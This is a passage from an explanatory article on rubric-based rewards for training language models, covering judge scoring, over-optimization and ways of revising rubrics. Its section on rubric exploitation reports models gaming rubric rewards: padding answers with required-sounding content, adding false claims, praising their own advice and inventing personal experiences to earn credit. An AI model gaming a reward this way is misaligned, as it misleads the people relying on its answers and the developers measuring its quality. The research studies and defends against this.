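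The best results came when the judge instead read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with doctors' rubrics, models trained on these ratings scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on ratings made without a rubric. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially "brittle".

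Part of the gain comes from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, the researchers varied what the judge had.

| What the judge had besides the question and response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

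A reference answer alone raised the score by about 8 points, and so did a rubric written without a reference answer. The importance labels seem to have mattered less than the criteria. In another test, removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls did not change it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses "anchor" to mean a whole rubric that holds the model's writing to a chosen style, rather than a label on a point of a scale. The researchers assembled over 10,000 rubrics and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,000 examples. The model's average score on seven benchmarks, most of them for writing and emotional intelligence, rose from 65.3 to 70.5, compared with 68.1 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. One benchmark, Judgemark, accounts for over a third of the gain, and the score on IFEval,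 a test of instruction following, fell by 1.9 points.

One of their rubrics calls for a plain narrative style and requires that a response feel genuine to the judge. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the trained model answered with a story about a moment on a mountain. A language model has no such memory, but the rubric has no criterion for whether the story is true, so an invented experience could earn full marks.

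Huang and colleagues also use functions that stretch the differences between high scores. Squaring the scores, for example, would widen the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 from 0.05 to about 0.09, though no such function can separate two answers that both score 0.95.

### Why mistakes about the best answers cost most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's accuracy matters most among the best responses a model can produce. Their argument starts from the standard training goal, in which τ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model π_ref. The response probabilities that achieve this goal exactly are

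π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ)

Training therefore multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its reward divided by τ. If τ is 0.1, the probability of a response with a reward of 1 is multiplied by about 148 times as much (e⁵) as that of a response with a reward of 0.5.

Suppose the true quality of the original model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the quality. With a penalty of 0.1, the top tenth of these responses makes up 63% of the trained model's output, and the bottom half makes up 0.7%. Reward errors on bad responses hardly matter, because the trained model almost never produces such responses. The table shows the average quality of the trained model's responses when the reward is right everywhere and when it is wrong only for the top tenth.

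| Reward for the top tenth | Average quality, penalty 0.1 | Average quality, penalty 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| All tied at 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| In reverse order | 0.89 | 0.92 |

With a large penalty, the three rewards give similar results, so a developer may not notice the fault. It becomes visible when the penalty is smaller. If the reward ranks the top tenth of answers in reverse order, lowering the penalty from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the average reward from 0.96 to 0.99, while the true quality falls from about 0.925 to 0.91. Researchers call this over-optimization.

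Zhang and colleagues prove a formula for the average quality, assuming the faulty reward has the same distribution as the correct one. Reversing the order of some responses satisfies this assumption because it only changes which response gets which score. Ties don't satisfy it, so the formula doesn't directly apply to them, and the table's figures for ties are calculated from the exponential weights instead.

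Ties also reduce how far training moves the model. With a penalty of 0.02, the KL divergence from the original model is about 2.0 when the top tenth ties and 2.9 when the reward is correct. A correct reward that moved the model only as far as the tied one would give an average quality of 0.95, barely above the 0.94 in the table. But with the ties in place, lowering the penalty cannot raise the average above 0.95, the middle of the top tenth, because every response in that tenth gets the same reward.

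The argument also describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote 16 answers per prompt, so at first only one or two in each group would come from the top tenth. Errors in scoring ordinary answers can therefore matter more early in training than the formula suggests.

### Refining a rubric with great answers

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and then improve it by comparing two answers. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one condition, GPT-4.1 repeated the process with four pairs of great answers, each time choosing the two that scored highest under the current rubric. In another, it chose from the answers of 16 models.

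One medical example concerns a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye. Two answers scored 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. GPT-4.1 then added criteria, including one for mentioning that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. The lower-scoring answer explained how the infection had spread through the veins of the face, but the new rubric had no criterion for that. The ranking therefore depends on which differences GPT-4.1 turns into criteria.

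The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each set of rubrics. The table shows how often the rubrics picked the answer GPT-4.1 preferred (rubric accuracy) and how often the trained model beat a stronger version of Qwen3 on one set of general prompts (win rate).

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weaker answers | Win rate after training |
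|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair fits the theory best. The good pair improved accuracy more on weaker answers, the great pair improved it more on strong ones, and the great pair produced the better model. The other rows are harder to interpret because accuracy rose on both kinds of answers.

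The researchers counted ties as errors, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that these rubrics did worse than guessing. Random guesses are right half the time, so a rubric could also raise accuracy from 40.3% to 49.2% just by breaking ties at random in about 18% of all pairs. The higher win rates suggest that the new criteria did more than break ties at random.

The main limitation is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues did this on purpose, so that a mismatch between two models' preferences would not obscure the effect of the rubrics. But the win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences, not whether people would share them. Tests with rubrics from experts offer some independent support. The health model's HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351, and the finance model's score on a similar test for finance rose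 from 0.269 to 0.302.

The researchers also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's choices between answers to the health prompts. A language model trained against one of these won 26.8% of comparisons when the reward model had learned from the original model's own answers, and 22.4% when it had learned from Gemini's great answers. A language model trained with the best rubrics won 34.4%. Great answers seem to help more when a model turns their differences into explicit criteria than when a small reward model has to learn the differences from about 5,000 pairs. With millions of pairs, as in Skywork-Reward-V2, reward models can learn from other models' answers too.

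### Criteria with a difficulty

A criterion that every answer meets has no effect on training with GRPO. Suppose one answer meets two of three equally weighted criteria and another meets one, so their rewards are 0.67 and 0.33. Adding a criterion that both meet changes the rewards to 0.75 and 0.50, but the advantages remain +1 and −1 because GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Adding a criterion that neither meets doesn't change the advantages either. A criterion that every answer meets can still be worth keeping, because it will affect training if the model starts to fail it.

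This happens often. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, got the same verdict for every answer in a group. They treat criteria as exam questions, using the same family of models that Choi and colleagues used to test AI judges. The probability that an answer of quality z meets a criterion is

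P(criterion met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which half the answers meet the criterion, and the discrimination a is how sharply the probability rises around that point. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the researchers update the network as the language model improves.

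The reward is the value of z that best explains an answer's whole pattern of verdicts, assuming that quality is normally distributed. Suppose a rubric has two criteria with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. An answer that meets only the easier criterion gets a reward of about 0.4, and one that meets only the harder criterion gets about 0.6. A weighted share with equal weights would give both answers 0.5.

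Breaking the tie this way makes sense if both criteria measure the same underlying quality. It can go wrong if the easier criterion is giving the right diagnosis and the harder one is stating an obscure fact about the disease, since most doctors would want the diagnosis to count for more. The method ignores the points the rubric's author assigned, because the points reflect a criterion's importance and the model estimates only how informative a verdict is about quality.

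A criterion is most informative when about half the answers meet it. Fisher information measures how precisely a verdict on the criterion estimates an answer's quality. For a criterion with a discrimination of 1, it is 0.64 when the answer's quality equals the criterion's difficulty and about 0.015 when the quality is 3 points higher. Yazdani and colleagues use Fisher information to choose which criteria to check. When the judge checked only half of them, the trained model scored within 0.1 points of one trained with ordinary GRPO and the full rubric.

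With every criterion checked, the method beat ordinary GRPO on Qwen3.5-4B by 1.7 percentage points in the average share of criteria met across four datasets. On two other models, it scored 0.2 points lower and 0.1 points higher. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain may partly be luck. The trained models also gave shorter answers in every comparison. A criterion that all answers meet still has some effect under this method, because it changes the estimate of each answer's quality by an amount that depends on the other verdicts.

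None of these calculations can distinguish between two answers with identical verdicts. Distinguishing between them requires adding a criterion to the rubric or using a judge that gives partial credit.

### How models exploit a rubric

A rubric reward can rise without the answers improving, either because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), working at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had developed their method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

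To detect wrong verdicts, they had three stronger models grade the same answers on the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied since the last check. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medical training, all three models rejected 39% of these verdicts early on and 65% by the end, weighted by importance. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge but doesn't report this kind of check.

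The judges made similar kinds of mistakes. In about a third of cases, a criterion required several things and the answer had only some of them. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. Rubric writers can prevent some of these errors by splitting compound criteria and naming the exact content they want.

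Better judging didn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales without the rubric, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

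The rubrics are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers present this as a correlation because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. Rubrics don't always lengthen answers. In *Autorubric*'s experiment, which used criteria about following instructions, the average response became a third shorter.

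This imbalance also makes other results harder to interpret. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight is for including something, so a higher score doesn't rule out the problem. In experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, training on fixed rubrics written by people raised the win rate on the AI-judged benchmark AlpacaEval from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the win rate corrected for length barely changed, going from 28.2% to 28.0%.

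### When credit survives deletion

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's credit depends on the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet one criterion, leaving general statements in place. For comparison, they also had GPT-5.5 make versions with general statements deleted and the required content kept.

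| Judge | Kept the credit after required content was deleted | Kept the credit after general statements were deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only mentioned that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still gave it credit. Fan and Yoon point out that a vague criterion such as "considers the patient's location" makes this error more likely, while "asks for the patient's location" makes clear what the answer has to do.

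Such credit can lead training to make a vague answer more likely instead of less likely. Suppose four answers all meet the other criteria, but only two include a question about the location. If the judge scores them correctly, those two have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. If the judge wrongly credits one vague answer, that answer's advantage rises from −1 to about +0.58, the same as for the two answers that include the question.

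To prevent this, Fan and Yoon have the judge score each criterion on three things: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. In the same project, a small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the response, which checks whether it contains the facts.

### Revising rubrics during training

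A criterion that a judge misapplies may need clearer wording, but a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, which may appear only during training, requires a new criterion. *CARE* (2026) makes this distinction and recommends updating rubrics as models learn to exploit them, much as developers collect new human feedback when a reward model becomes unreliable.

Between stages of training, Huang and colleagues looked for answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks behind them into types and wrote a rubric against them for all later stages. One trick was self-praise, such as an answer that called its own advice highly relevant. A response that failed the new rubric could lose its credit on every other criterion. They report that training became more stable and could run for longer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a project called DR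 Tulu continuously adds rules against new tricks.

Rezaei and colleagues revise the rubric at every step. A language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and turns the differences into about eight new criteria for each prompt. For the limewater question, one such criterion could penalize irrelevant chemistry. Adding these criteria to the human rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. The length-corrected win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the uncorrected gain. When the language model was given one answer at a time instead of a pair, the uncorrected win rate reached only 48.1%. As with the guidelines for Skywork-Reward-V2, comparing two answers seems to help a model identify the important differences.

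Small rubric revisions can go in circles if each one responds only to the latest answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *AMARIS* by keeping a record of past failures and rubric changes, which a language model consults before each revision. The language model can close a loophole, leave the rubric alone, or raise the standard once the model being trained reliably meets the current criteria. Raising the standard means that answers that used to tie at full marks can get different scores again. The trained model scored 41.6% on GPQA-Diamond and 36.0 on HealthBench, compared with 38.8% and 33.0 for the strongest alternatives they tested. The system also analyzes each answer with extra information, which can include the correct answer, so the record may not explain the whole gain.

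*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a defense that needs no new criteria. At each step, the developer randomly leaves out some criteria, so the model can't rely on a fixed template that satisfies them all. This doesn't help break ties between top-scoring answers, because an answer that meets every criterion also meets every subset of them.

If a language model revises the criteria to fit the answers it sees, the rubric may drift towards whatever the trained model already does, and the reward will rise without any improvement. Fan and Yoon allow revisions to clarify a criterion but not to change what it requires. They accept a revision only if it makes the judge agree more often with reference judgments on cases kept out of training. Compared with GRPO and an unchanging judge, their full method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points, depending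 on the model. On HealthBench's harder questions, the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. These figures combine the effects of stricter scoring, factual questions and revised rubrics, so they don't show how much the revisions contributed.
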